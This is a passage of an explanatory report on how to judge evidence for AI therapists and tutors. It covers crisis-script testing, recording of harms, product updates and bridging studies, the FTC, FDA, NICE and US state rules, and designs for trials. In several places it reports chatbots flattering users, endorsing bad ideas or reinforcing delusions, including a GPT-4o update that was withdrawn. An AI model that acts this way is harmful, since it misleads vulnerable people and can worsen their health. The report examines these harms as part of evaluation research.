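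*Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* tested how an AI therapist responds in a crisis. Two psychotherapists acted out 12 scripted scenarios about suicide and substance use with an on-screen character that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Two other psychotherapists rated its replies, finding problems in 29 per cent of the conversations and rating 12.5 per cent highly critical. If each tester acted out every script, these percentages represent seven and three conversations out of 24. Newer models may do better. No human therapist faced the same scripts, so the study can't show whether the AI was worse than a person.

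AI can also cause harm by agreeing too readily. Encouragement may help someone who underrates their abilities, but could be dangerous for someone who wrongly believes that the neighbours are spying on them. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cites case reports in which conversational AI reinforced delusions or contributed to unsafe health decisions, but case reports don't show how often this happens. The Kai and Wysa trials excluded people with psychosis, so they were unlikely to detect this harm.

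People may also come to rely on a chatbot too much. The loneliest Kai users spent about 124 minutes a week with it, twice as long as the least lonely. They also improved more, so they may have used Kai heavily because it met a need. But some of them may have put less effort into friendships, and twelve weeks of symptom scores wouldn't reveal that.

Some users feel rejected by chatbots. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* describes 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, of whom 12 reported stress related to AI. Three of the 12 said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. These reports are a reason to ask about such experiences in trials, but with so few patients and no comparison group, the study can't be used to estimate how common they are.

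### How trials record harm

*Adverse events* are harmful or unwanted developments during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused them. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found that no study it reviewed had reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot. But many of the studies reported nothing about adverse events, so this is only weak evidence that the chatbots are safe.

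The Wysa researchers found no adverse events in patients' notes. They acknowledge that the notes would include only what patients had told the service or what a crisis service had reported. Someone who felt worse after a chat and told nobody would not appear. The researchers had also planned to count emergency department visits and calls to a crisis line, but ran out of time. They had tried to exclude anyone with suicidal thoughts from the group of 30, but four users triggered the app's own request for urgent help, and the software flagged suicidal language from one user.

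*A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* describes a more careful approach, in which adverse events included worse psychotic symptoms, new suicidal thoughts, and increased anxiety and agitation. The researchers measured patients' symptoms before and after treatment, and a facilitator watched every session and could alert the patient's psychiatrist. These precautions make harm easier to notice, but the facilitator may also prevent some of the harm that would occur if patients used the chatbot alone.

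A small trial can't rule out rare harms, even if its records are perfect. If 300 people use a chatbot and none has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. In a product with a million users, that would be 10,000 people.

Human therapy causes harm too. Psychotherapy researchers often quote estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of adult clients finish therapy worse off than they started. Some of them would have got worse anyway, but others may have had a poor therapist or the wrong treatment. The study of early psychosis mentioned earlier concluded that therapy could harm patients who had a bad alliance with their therapist. A few therapists also exploit clients sexually or financially, which software has no motive to do. Trials of human therapy have often not recorded harms, so even for human therapy, an old trial that reports no harms is weak evidence of safety.

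Claims of harm need a control group as much as claims of benefit do. In the Kai trial, anxiety rose among students in group therapy, but it rose just as much among those on the waiting list. Without that comparison, the rise would have seemed to be the psychologists' fault. Critics of chatbots should apply the same standard to users who get worse. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by using the symptom scores they already collect to report how many people in each group deteriorated by a set amount.

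### Whether AI use displaces human care

A chatbot could also harm people by keeping them from better help. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, as the researchers had predicted. Hurroz's *Times Are Changing*, a blog post from a company that makes journaling software, says that about three in ten students in each group wanted therapy at the start, and that this share fell among Kai users, rose among students on the waiting list and stayed about the same in group therapy.

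Students who feel better have less need of a therapist, so a fall in their wish for therapy may be a good result, and it may free appointments for others. But some students may have stayed unwell and stopped looking for help because they had Kai. About half of the Kai users who began with clinical levels of depression still had them after 12 weeks. If the wish for therapy fell in that group too, Kai was probably displacing care that some of them needed, whereas a fall only among those who had recovered would be little cause for worry.

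These figures also measure intentions to seek care rather than actual appointments. Medical Dialogues' *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* notes that the trial did not fully assess students' use of health care.

Some people use chatbots alongside therapy. In the Belgian survey, 42 of the 73 students who had used a chatbot for their mental health were in treatment or had been in the past, and 35 of those 42 had not told their therapist. Those who had already finished treatment may have had no therapist to tell. But a therapist who doesn't know that a client uses a chatbot can't correct its bad advice, or notice that the client is discussing the hardest subjects with it instead.

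In the Wysa trial, patients with the app had an average of 5.7 NHS sessions and patients without it had 5.9, so Wysa doesn't seem to have drawn people away from therapy. But these patients had already asked for therapy and reached the front of the queue. A chatbot is more likely to replace therapy for people who download it before contacting any service.

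## Product updates and the rules on citing evidence

A company that has run a good trial of its own AI still has to show that the results apply to the product it sells today. Therapists change slowly, but a software update can change an AI provider overnight for every user. Limbic tested its app against a workbook in mid-2024, and the journal article appeared in 2026. Citing an old trial as evidence for a new version is extrapolation, as is citing trials of human therapists, though the old version is usually much more similar to the current product.

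### What can change after a trial

An update can change any of these parts of a product:

- **The language model.** Many app makers rent their model from another company, which can alter or retire it on its own schedule. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas, then withdrew the update within days.
- **The instructions.** Bastani's two maths tutors both ran on GPT-4, but only the unrestricted one detectably lowered exam scores.
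- **The interface.** A chat window that opens by itself may get different use from one that people have to look for.
- **The safety filters.** A stricter filter may block dangerous advice, but it may also cut off conversations that some users needed.

On 29 January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy switched to a Khanmigo chat that opens by default. The estimated gain in maths was 0.02 SD in the winter term before the switch and 0.07 SD in the spring term after it, but Oreopoulos and Low found that the differences between the trial's five terms were no larger than chance could explain. The estimates therefore don't support a seller's claim that the new default more than tripled the effect. After the trial, Khan Academy released a broader redesign that activates Khanmigo throughout practice, so the trial's two years of data come from versions that the company has since replaced.

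A trial can also outlive its product altogether. Woebot, the chatbot in the early student trial described above, closed its app in June 2025.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many existing standards for trials assume the treatment stays the same. It advises researchers to "pin" the model, keeping one version throughout the trial, and to treat the findings as applying only to that configuration until further evidence extends them. Pinning makes the result easier to interpret, but customers may be using a different version by the time the result appears. If researchers let the product update during the trial, they estimate an average effect over several versions. That average may be closer to what customers get, but researchers can't tell which version produced the benefit.

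### Whether a newer version works better

Unfavourable results go out of date too. A company whose 2023 chatbot failed in a trial can reasonably say that its 2026 chatbot is a different product, and critics shouldn't cite the old failure as if nothing had changed. How much a better model would help depends on why the old product failed. A better model could probably fix the formulaic replies in Huang's trial, but not the lack of use in the Wysa trial.

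An update may also make a model more capable without making it a better tutor or therapist. Teachers in the LearnLM trial mostly corrected problems such as pacing, not factual errors, so a model that was better at maths would have prevented very few of their corrections. A more capable model can even be a worse tutor if it is better at doing the pupil's work, and a more fluent AI therapist may be more convincing when it agrees with a delusion.

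A sensible starting point is to keep the old estimate and widen the range around it. Suppose a trial found an effect of 0.30 SD, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.40, and updates of this kind rarely change the effect by more than 0.10 SD in either direction. The new version's range is then about 0.16 to 0.44 SD. The 0.10 SD figure for updates is invented, and researchers would have to compare successive versions of the same products to find the real one.

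### Bridging studies

Drug companies face the same problem when they change a medicine after its trials. If a company reformulates a pill, regulators don't usually ask it to repeat every trial. The company can often give the old and new pills to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measure how much of the drug reaches the blood. In the United States, the pills generally count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of these amounts lies within 80 to 125 per cent. A smaller study like this, which connects existing evidence to a changed product or a new population, is called a *bridging study*.

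The blood test works because the drug acts through the bloodstream, so equal levels should have equal effects. AI providers have no such measure. Session ratings are the obvious candidate, but they predict outcomes poorly even among human therapists. A bridging study for an AI would therefore have to test several things:

1. **Replies.** Developers give the old and new versions the same scripted messages, including messages from people in crisis. If the new version gets through 3,000 crisis scripts without a dangerous reply, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 for clients who resemble the scripts.
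2. **Use.** The company randomly assigns new users to the old or new version, then compares how often they return and how much of the work they do themselves.
3. **Outcomes.** The company compares the same users' symptoms, or their scores on a test taken without the AI. With a margin of 0.10 SD, this takes about 2,100 people per group.

A reworded menu might need only the first test. A new language model changes every reply, so that update should normally go through all three tests. The product needs a new trial if the company removes the staff who monitored conversations or starts selling an adult product to children. In the second case, comparing versions among adults wouldn't show how the product affects children.

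Many small companies don't have 4,200 new users to study, and no company should delay an urgent safety fix for months. A company can release the fix at once and test it afterwards, provided it stops presenting the old results as results for the new version. A company with a large user base has less excuse for skipping the comparison, since software firms often release updates to a random share of users anyway. But it can run the comparison only until its supplier retires the old model.

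### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a procedure for medical software whose makers expect to keep changing it. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each must pass, and the likely risks and benefits. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one.

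An AI therapist's plan might permit a new model if the model passes the crisis scripts, users do at least as many exercises with it as with the old one, and the maker can restore the old version. A plan that simply permitted "improved models" would be harder to justify, because the changes have to be specific enough to test. A company that rents its model can't describe changes that its supplier hasn't announced.

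FDA staff explained these plans at the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee meeting on generative AI for mental health in November 2025, according to the FDA's account of the meeting. But a plan applies only to an authorized device, and the FDA had not authorized any AI therapist of this kind by autumn 2026.

### Health claims in American advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, issued its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* in 2022. The guidance covers all health products and requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims, which generally means randomized trials in people. It also tells advertisers to check that the research matches their product by asking whether the dose and formulation are the same, whether the study's participants resemble the customers, and whether the product is "administered in the same manner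 as the product in the study". An AI product advertised with trials of human therapists clearly differs on the last point.

Several of the guidance's examples resemble AI products:

- A company sells a plant extract made by a different method from the one in the trials, and it has a different chemical profile. The company shouldn't rely on those trials alone.
- A drink combines two ingredients that researchers have tested separately. The company may need a study of the drink, because the combination may act differently.
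- A brain-training company accurately quotes a medical institution that recommends mental stimulation. It still needs trials of its own program.

The first example applies to updates as well as to borrowed evidence. If a chatbot keeps the name and therapy manual of the tested version but runs on a new model, it may be like the extract with a different chemical profile.

The FTC doesn't forbid extrapolation, but it tells advertisers to consider whether significant differences make it inappropriate. It relies on experts in the field to say what evidence a claim needs. In another example, independent trials of a similar formulation help to support a company's claim, but the company also has a good trial of its own product. Evidence from human therapy could support a chatbot's claims in the same way. The FTC also considers how costly and feasible the research would be, but this gives chatbot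 makers little help in avoiding a trial, since Therabot's researchers could detect an effect on depression in four weeks.

The FTC's guidance is not itself law. *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* (Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a maker of sinus products argued that the FTC had no power to demand the evidence the guidance calls for. A federal judge in Utah dismissed the case as premature, so the guidance stands, but another company could raise the same argument if the FTC sues it.

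Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI Powered Detection App Gets FTC Scrutiny* reports that FTC staff warned HeHealth, which claimed its AI app could detect sexually transmitted infections, that unsubstantiated health claims are unlawful. The company withdrew the app and its advertising.

Claims for tutors and career coaches mostly fall outside the health guidance, but advertisers still need a reasonable basis for them. The rules apply to selling to employers as well as to individuals. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) reports thirteen FTC cases since 2024 over exaggerated claims about AI. Seven of the latest eight concerned marketing to other businesses.

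### When an AI therapist is a medical device

Whether the FDA regulates a chatbot depends largely on its *intended use*, which the maker's claims help to establish. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee's November 2025 meeting covered products intended to "diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition". A chatbot sold for depression would fit that description, while one sold for everyday stress might not. The FDA also chooses not to regulate some low-risk functions that legally count as devices. In its commentary *Paranoid Android*, the law firm AGG expects the boundary between wellness and clinical use to be critical.

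The FDA separates evidence for a therapy from evidence for the software that delivers it, under a regulation that predates chatbots built on language models. The regulation covers prescription software that provides behavioural therapy alongside a clinician's care. The maker must submit clinical data that describe a validated model of therapy, and must then validate that model "as implemented by the device". Trials of human therapists can help with the first requirement but not the second. The maker also can't get clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a therapist, because clearance requires comparison with another legally marketed device.

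The FDA has not decided what more it will require for generative AI. At the 2025 meeting, staff asked the committee about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to depressed children. Law360 reports that the members sat in silence until the chair, Ami Bhatt, said they were "so concerned that we don't know what to say". The FDA's background paper for the meeting states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so companies shouldn't cite it as a standard they have met.

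On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices of all kinds. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper bases risk on how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. A chatbot that treats severe depression without a clinician would rank high on both. The FDA asked for views and set no new requirement. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

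Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the FDA's list of 1,614 authorized AI devices on 29 September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. The FDA has authorized a few narrower digital treatments, such as Motivista, a prescription product for some symptoms of schizophrenia, which it cleared in July 2026. Future products may not always need authorization before patients use them. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal pilot that lets medical AI reach patients before it is proven safe. The maker of a product in such a pilot could truthfully advertise that patients use it with the FDA's knowledge, but that would not be evidence that the product works.

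### Evidence tiers for schools and the NHS

American education law accepts weaker evidence than the FTC does for health claims. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 sorts evidence for a school activity into four tiers:

| Tier | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | A significant benefit in at least one well-run experiment |
| Moderate | A significant benefit in at least one well-run quasi-experiment, which compares groups without random assignment |
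| Promising | A significant benefit in at least one well-run correlational study that adjusts for selection bias |
| Demonstrates a rationale | High-quality research or a positive evaluation suggesting that the activity is likely to help, plus continuing efforts to study its effects |

A maker of an AI tutor could meet the lowest tier with research on human tutoring, as long as someone goes on to study the AI's effects. That is a reasonable rule for trying out new ideas, since people have to use a product before anyone can show that it works. But Congress allows certain federal grants for improving struggling schools to pay only for activities in the top three tiers.

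The law doesn't say how broadly to define an activity. If the activity is "tutoring", hundreds of experiments support it, and a careless buyer might place an AI tutor in the strong tier even if no experiment has tested that product. The law also sets no expiry date for evidence, so a study of a product's first version could support the purchase of its tenth.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes an evidence standards framework for digital health technologies, which it substantially revised in 2022. The framework is for companies and for the people who decide what the health service buys, and meeting it doesn't mean that NICE has approved a product. Higher-stakes software needs more evidence. Software that treats a condition should have good evidence that the technology itself improves relevant outcomes, while software that gives general health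 information needs less. NICE also asks the company and the buyer to agree on how they will track use and performance over time. Tracking can help them notice if an update makes the product worse, though a fall in performance could also come from a change in the patients.

### State laws on AI therapy

Some American states restrict AI therapy regardless of the evidence for it. An August 2025 Illinois law prohibits offering or advertising therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. A Nevada law passed the same year forbids AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care.

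Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. A company there can gain some legal protection by adopting and filing a safety policy. Among other things, the policy must provide for testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to check that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This is one of the few rules that require a comparison with human providers, though the comparison covers only risk, not benefit. Because testing must continue after release, it should also cover updates.

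General-purpose chatbots may face similar claims. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment.

Supporters of a ban can point out that a licensed therapist is accountable in ways that an app is not. But Illinois's ban would keep out an AI that had matched therapists in an excellent trial, while a product marketed as self-help with no evidence may stay on sale. Companies are then safest describing their products more vaguely, which doesn't help customers judge whether they work.

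### "Based on CBT, proven in hundreds of trials"

Suppose a company puts this sentence on the website of a chatbot for depression. The chatbot teaches CBT exercises, and hundreds of trials have tested CBT delivered by therapists, but nobody has tested the chatbot.

| Rule | "Based on CBT" | "Proven in hundreds of trials" |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Acceptable as a description of the content, but not as a promise of benefit | Deceptive, because it suggests that the trials tested the chatbot |
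| FDA rule for therapy software | Helps to show that the therapy is valid | Does not validate the device |
| Education law, top three tiers | Not enough | Enough only if the school counts CBT itself as the activity |
| Education law, lowest tier | Enough for a rationale, if someone studies the effects | Supports the rationale |
| NICE | Helps to explain how the product should work | Not enough for a product that treats depression |
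| Illinois | May suggest that the company is offering therapy | Irrelevant, because no licensed professional conducts the sessions |

The education rows apply if a school wants the chatbot for its pupils. Under the lowest tier, the company's argument counts as a reason to try the product, which is a fair use of borrowed evidence. The FTC, the FDA and NICE would want evidence about the chatbot itself before accepting that it relieves depression.

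The FTC would probably object to the two halves of the sentence together, even if each could be read innocently on its own. In its guidance, the FTC concludes that describing a sports drink as having a "clinically tested ingredient" implies that the drink has a proven benefit. Small print saying that the chatbot is not a treatment wouldn't solve this, because a disclaimer can't contradict the main claim.

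The company could instead write: "This app teaches exercises from CBT. Therapists have used CBT successfully in many trials, but we have not yet tested whether the app relieves depression." If the company later runs a trial, it should report the result with the trial's date and the version tested, and say how the app has changed since.

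## Study designs that would settle the question

No single trial could support everything companies say about AI providers, and some claims are much cheaper to test than others. The sample sizes below give each trial a 90 per cent chance of success if the stated effect is real and nobody drops out.

| Claim | Cheapest design that could support it | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Better than nothing" | Randomly assign people to the AI or a waiting list | 470 for an effect of 0.30 SD |
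| "Better than the same content without AI" | The AI or a workbook with the same exercises | 1,050 if the AI adds 0.20 SD, 4,200 if it adds 0.10 SD |
| "Not much worse than a human" | The AI, a human provider or no treatment | 1,870 to show that the AI keeps half of a human effect of 0.30 SD |
| "Works for the same reasons" | A factorial trial that varies the suspected reasons | 4,200 for an interaction of 0.20 SD |
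| "Works unsupervised at scale" | Randomly assign whole clinics or schools, and count everyone offered the AI | 2,100 in 42 clinics for an effect of 0.20 SD |

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. An AI might do nearly as well as therapists in a closely monitored trial but fail in a clinic where nobody reminds patients to log in.

### Crossing the provider with the stated identity

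A *factorial trial* varies two or more things at once and gives each combination to a different group. To learn why an AI does better or worse than a person, researchers could vary both who writes the messages and what clients are told about the writer. The sessions would have to be text only, because a voice or a face would reveal whether the provider was human. The table adds to the earlier invented example of a therapist and a chatbot a cell for a therapist whom clients believe to be an AI. All effects are measured against an untreated fifth group.

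| | Clients hear "human" | Clients hear "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes | 0.60 SD | 0.50 SD |
| AI writes | 0.50 SD | 0.40 SD |

The top left cell is ordinary online therapy and the bottom right is an AI product that clients are told is AI. Switching from the first to the second reduces the effect by 0.20 SD. The added cell lets researchers see that the writer and the label contribute to this loss independently. Changing either one reduces the effect by 0.10 SD, regardless of the other.

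Suppose instead that the openly human therapist still achieves 0.60 SD but the other three cells are all 0.40. Switching to AI still reduces the benefit by 0.20 SD, but now a therapist's replies help more only when clients know that a person wrote them. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Making its AI write as well as a therapist would let a company recover half the loss in the first case but none of it here, because a therapist does no better than the AI when clients think software wrote the replies.

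Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had participants rate relationship advice under all four combinations of writer (human or AI) and label (human or AI). On a five-point scale, people's advice scored 3.64 with a human label and 3.52 with an AI label, while GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 and 3.91. The writer mattered more than the label, and neither the label nor its interaction with the writer had a significant effect. But the participants were rating advice to somebody else, which is very different from being treated for depression.

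The analysis also left out 288 of the 931 participants because they couldn't recall their instructions. That left 268 people with the AI label and 218 with the human label, so if the groups started out about equal, the human label was harder to remember or believe. People who remember what they read may differ from people who don't, so a treatment trial should analyze everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

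Researchers should still measure whether clients believe they are talking to a human or an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 509 people talked to a chatbot that carried no label. Afterwards, 98 per cent correctly said they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 per cent remembered a label nobody had shown them. A "human" label on a chatbot may therefore convince few people, and asking clients whether they remember the label would not show whether they believed it.

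The human providers also have to write their own messages. To ensure this, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) disabled copying and pasting. A therapy trial would also need to slow the AI's replies to human speed, which would remove one of the AI's advantages.

Treatment trials could easily measure whether clients prefer a human or an AI. In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said which they would choose before researchers assigned them to one or the other regardless of their answer. A treatment trial could do the same, then report results separately for clients who got the provider they wanted.

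### Why interactions take so many people

With N people split evenly, the provider's average effect is the difference between the two halves of the sample. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is 2/√N in SDs. The interaction is the provider's effect under the "human" label minus its effect under the "AI" label. Each of these two effects uses only half the people, and both add error, so the standard error doubles to 4/√N. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so a trial needs about 1,050 people to detect an average provider effect of 0.20 SD and about 4,200 to detect an interaction of the same size.

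Interactions are often smaller than average effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, takes half the size as a reasonable default. Detecting an interaction that small requires sixteen times the sample needed to detect the average effect, compared with four times if the two were the same size. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect would have about a 10 per cent chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it did detect one, the estimate would on average be more than three times too large.

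The multiple depends on how the provider's effect varies with the label. In the second case above, the provider's effect is 0.20 SD under one label and zero under the other, so the average effect is 0.10 SD and the interaction is 0.20 SD. Detecting either one takes about 4,200 people.

A factorial trial can test two treatments with the number of participants normally needed to test one, but only if the treatments don't interact. According to *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025), one trial generally can't both reduce the number of participants this way and measure an interaction well, and many trials that set out to study interactions are too small.

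### Adding human check-ins

A third factor could be a weekly message from a staff member asking whether the client did the exercises. This makes eight groups, but estimating average effects requires no extra people, because half the sample gets the messages and half doesn't. *Optimizing Self-Monitoring in a Digital Weight Loss Intervention (Spark)*, for example, is the protocol for a trial with eight groups of only 22 people. Its 176 participants were enough to look for average effects of about half a standard deviation.

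The most informative result would show whether check-ins help the AI's clients more than the therapist's. If check-ins improve outcomes by 0.15 SD for the AI's clients and 0.05 SD for the therapist's, missing accountability explains 0.10 SD of the AI's shortfall. Confirming a difference that small would take nearly 17,000 people. A company that only wants to know whether to pay for check-ins can test its AI with and without them. That test requires no deception and needs about 1,870 people to detect a benefit of 0.15 SD.

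### Deception and its alternatives

Two of the four cells in the provider-and-label trial require lying to participants. Drug researchers have the same problem with the *balanced placebo design*, in which people receive either a drug or a placebo and are told, truthfully or not, which one it is. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman wrote in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005) that they knew of no trial that had used this design with patients. In the 2026 trial of AI feedback for social anxiety, described earlier, researchers did lie to half of the people who received feedback.

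Deceiving participants matters more when the treatment is a conversation. Clients who believe an AI is a human therapist may tell it things they would never have typed into a company's software, and finding out later could put them off seeking help. Researchers usually explain the deception at the end and let people withdraw their data, but Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, points out that this doesn't give participants back the choice of whether to take part.

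Miller and colleagues recommend *authorized deception*, in which the consent form tells people that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed some aspects of the study, that an ethics committee has checked the description of the risks, and that participants will hear the truth at the end. In one experiment with 68 psychology students, such a warning made no difference to the answers, though psychology students may expect to be deceived anyway. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises the concern that participants would try to guess which part was untrue, and that some would become anxious. In this therapy trial the guess would be easy, since many people would immediately wonder whether their therapist was a bot.

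Another option is to tell all clients, truthfully, that their provider may be a human or an AI. Um calls this *disjunctive informing*. The trial can then compare the two providers among clients who aren't sure which they have, but it can't estimate the effect of telling them. Asking clients which they believed they had doesn't solve this, because people who got better may conclude that they must have had a human.

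Researchers could also change clients' beliefs without lying by varying the odds of getting a human. They could randomly assign half the clients to a pool where 80 per cent get a human and half to one where 20 per cent do, and tell each pool its true odds. Among clients who got the AI, those in the first pool would mostly have expected a person, while those in the second would mostly have expected software. Comparing their outcomes would estimate the effect of the expectation. Odds probably shift beliefs less than a flat statement would, so the trial would have to be larger.

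### Estimating the retention ratio

Suppose a three-group trial gives 935 pupils an AI tutor, 467 a human tutor and 468 neither. Human tutoring raises scores by 0.30 SD and the AI by 0.24 SD, so the retention ratio is 80 per cent.

Researchers can find a confidence interval for the ratio of the AI's effect to the human effect by testing possible ratios one at a time. For a ratio of 60 per cent, they test whether the AI's effect differs from 60 per cent of the human effect by more than chance would explain. If it doesn't, 60 per cent belongs in the interval. Here the interval runs from about 50 to 124 per cent, so even with 1,870 pupils, the AI might have been half as effective as the tutors or more effective than them.

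A depression trial in Brazil tested whether a weak electric current applied to the scalp kept more than half of an antidepressant's effect (Brunoni, Sampaio-Junior and colleagues, 2014, *The Escitalopram versus Electric Current Therapy for Treating Depression Clinical Study (ELECT-TDCS)*). *Trial of Electrical Direct-Current Therapy versus Escitalopram for Depression* (2017) reports that depression scores fell by 11.3 points with the drug, 9.0 with the current and 5.8 with placebo. Compared with placebo, the drug's effect was therefore 5.5 points and the current's was 3.2, or 58 per cent of the drug's. The same method gives an interval of roughly 18 to 93 per cent for this ratio. The current clearly beat placebo, but with 245 patients the trial couldn't show that it kept half of the drug's effect.

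The ratio becomes unstable when the human effect is small, because the divisor could be close to zero. If the tutoring trial had found effects of 0.10 SD for people and 0.08 SD for the AI, the ratio would still be 80 per cent, but its interval would include every possible number. The interval was also wide in the three-group coaching trial by De Haan and colleagues, which had about 38 people per group. The chatbot's ratio on the first goal was 32 per cent, with an interval from roughly −80 to 105 per cent. Researchers should always report the two effects and the difference between them, and add the ratio only when the human effect is clearly above zero.

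A trial needs many more people to show that a new treatment preserves more of an established treatment's effect. Scharpenberg and Brannath (2023), in *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design*, calculate that when the established treatment has an effect of 0.50 SD, about 800 people are enough to show that the new one loses no more than half of it. Showing that it loses no more than a quarter takes about 2,800. If the established treatment does badly in the trial, their design requires the new one to beat the untreated group by at least half of the established treatment's past effect.

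### Trials in ordinary services

A clinic can offer patients an AI but can't make them use it. A trial meant to guide clinics should therefore randomize the offer and report the intention-to-treat effect.

Suppose 40 per cent of patients offered an AI use it, 5 per cent of those not offered it use it anyway, and the offered group finishes 0.07 SD better. If the offer helps only by getting people to use the AI, the effect on those who used it because of the offer is 0.07 divided by 0.35, or 0.20 SD. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the 0.07 as the main result and the 0.20 as a check. The 0.20 is wrong if the offer has effects of its own, such as when patients who wanted a therapist feel dismissed and give up. Low use also means that a trial needs more people. If only 40 per cent of those offered the AI use it, detecting the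 average effect across everyone offered it takes about six times as many people as it would if they all used it.

Researchers should sometimes randomize whole clinics or schools (a *cluster trial*). If an AI takes some patients off a clinic's waiting list, the others see a therapist sooner. A trial that randomized patients within that clinic would underestimate the AI's benefit, because the control group would benefit too. But patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. With 50 patients per clinic and 2 per cent of the variation in outcomes lying between clinics, a cluster trial needs about twice as many people as a trial that randomizes individuals. Outcomes vary more between schools, so a tutoring trial could need several times as many, although adjusting for pupils' earlier scores reduces the number.

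A service might also start everybody with the AI and move those who don't improve to a person. Researchers can test this by randomizing people twice, as in the weight-loss trial of 400 adults that Northwestern University described. Half started with an app alone and half with the app and a human coach. Researchers checked their weight after two, four and eight weeks, and randomly assigned anyone losing less than half a pound a week to a modest or a vigorous increase in treatment. HealthDay's *activity tracker scale plus phone app may aid weight loss* reports that after six months, people who started with the app alone had lost 2.8 kg and those who started with both had lost 4.8 kg, so adding help for people who were struggling hadn't made up for the weaker start.

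The outcome depends on how researchers define non-response. In *Feasibility of the “LvL UP” trial*, a pilot of digital lifestyle coaching in Singapore, participants counted as non-responders after four weeks if they had completed fewer than six sessions or rated the sessions' usefulness below four out of five. That rule would give more treatment to someone who recovered after three sessions and stopped, but not to someone who used the app faithfully and got worse. In a therapy trial, a symptom score would be a better way to decide who gets more treatment.

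Giving extra help to those who need it may still be a sensible use of expensive staff. TrialX's *SMARTer Weight Loss Management* describes a follow-on trial that compares stepped care with the standard diabetes prevention programme and a self-guided control, and measures costs.

### What mediation analysis can show

*Mediation analysis* estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, such as doing more exercises. Suppose a trial randomly assigns clients to an AI or a control group, the AI's clients do more exercises, and those who do the most improve the most. The trial shows that the AI increased the exercises, but not that the exercises caused the improvement, because nobody randomized the exercises and clients who are already recovering may find them easier to do. These results therefore don't establish that the AI works in the same way as a therapist.

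This problem is worse with conversations because clients help shape them, as in Fresh and Shin's example of the rude chatbot. The AI's opening message is an exception because researchers can randomize it before the client types anything.

Mediation analysis is better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. If clients improve more with an AI than with a workbook but do no more exercises, extra practice probably isn't the reason. To confirm an explanation, researchers have to change the suspected cause, as in the trial of check-ins. Even then, an AI told to be warmer may also write longer replies, and the extra length could be what helps.

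### A programme for one product

A full programme for an AI that delivers CBT to adults with mild to moderate depression might look like this. The sample sizes in the first three stages allow for some dropout.

| Stage | Comparison | People | Follow-up | Stop or redesign if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-matched pilot | AI or a workbook with the same exercises | 240 | 3 months | People use the AI no more than the workbook, or it gives dangerous replies |
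| Three-group trial | AI, therapist or waiting list | 1,000 | 12 weeks for everyone, then 12 months for the two treated groups | More people get clearly worse with the AI than on the waiting list, or a useful benefit is already very unlikely halfway through |
| Routine-service trial | Clinics with or without the AI | 2,600 in 42 clinics | 12 months | Serious incidents rise, or patients who need a therapist stop seeking one |
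| Monitoring and bridging | New version or old version | 4,200 for a major update | 3 months | The new version fails the crisis scripts or users fare worse |

The pilot is too small to measure the AI's effect on symptoms, but it can detect a large difference in use, such as 50 per cent of people in one group still active in the last week against 30 per cent in the other.

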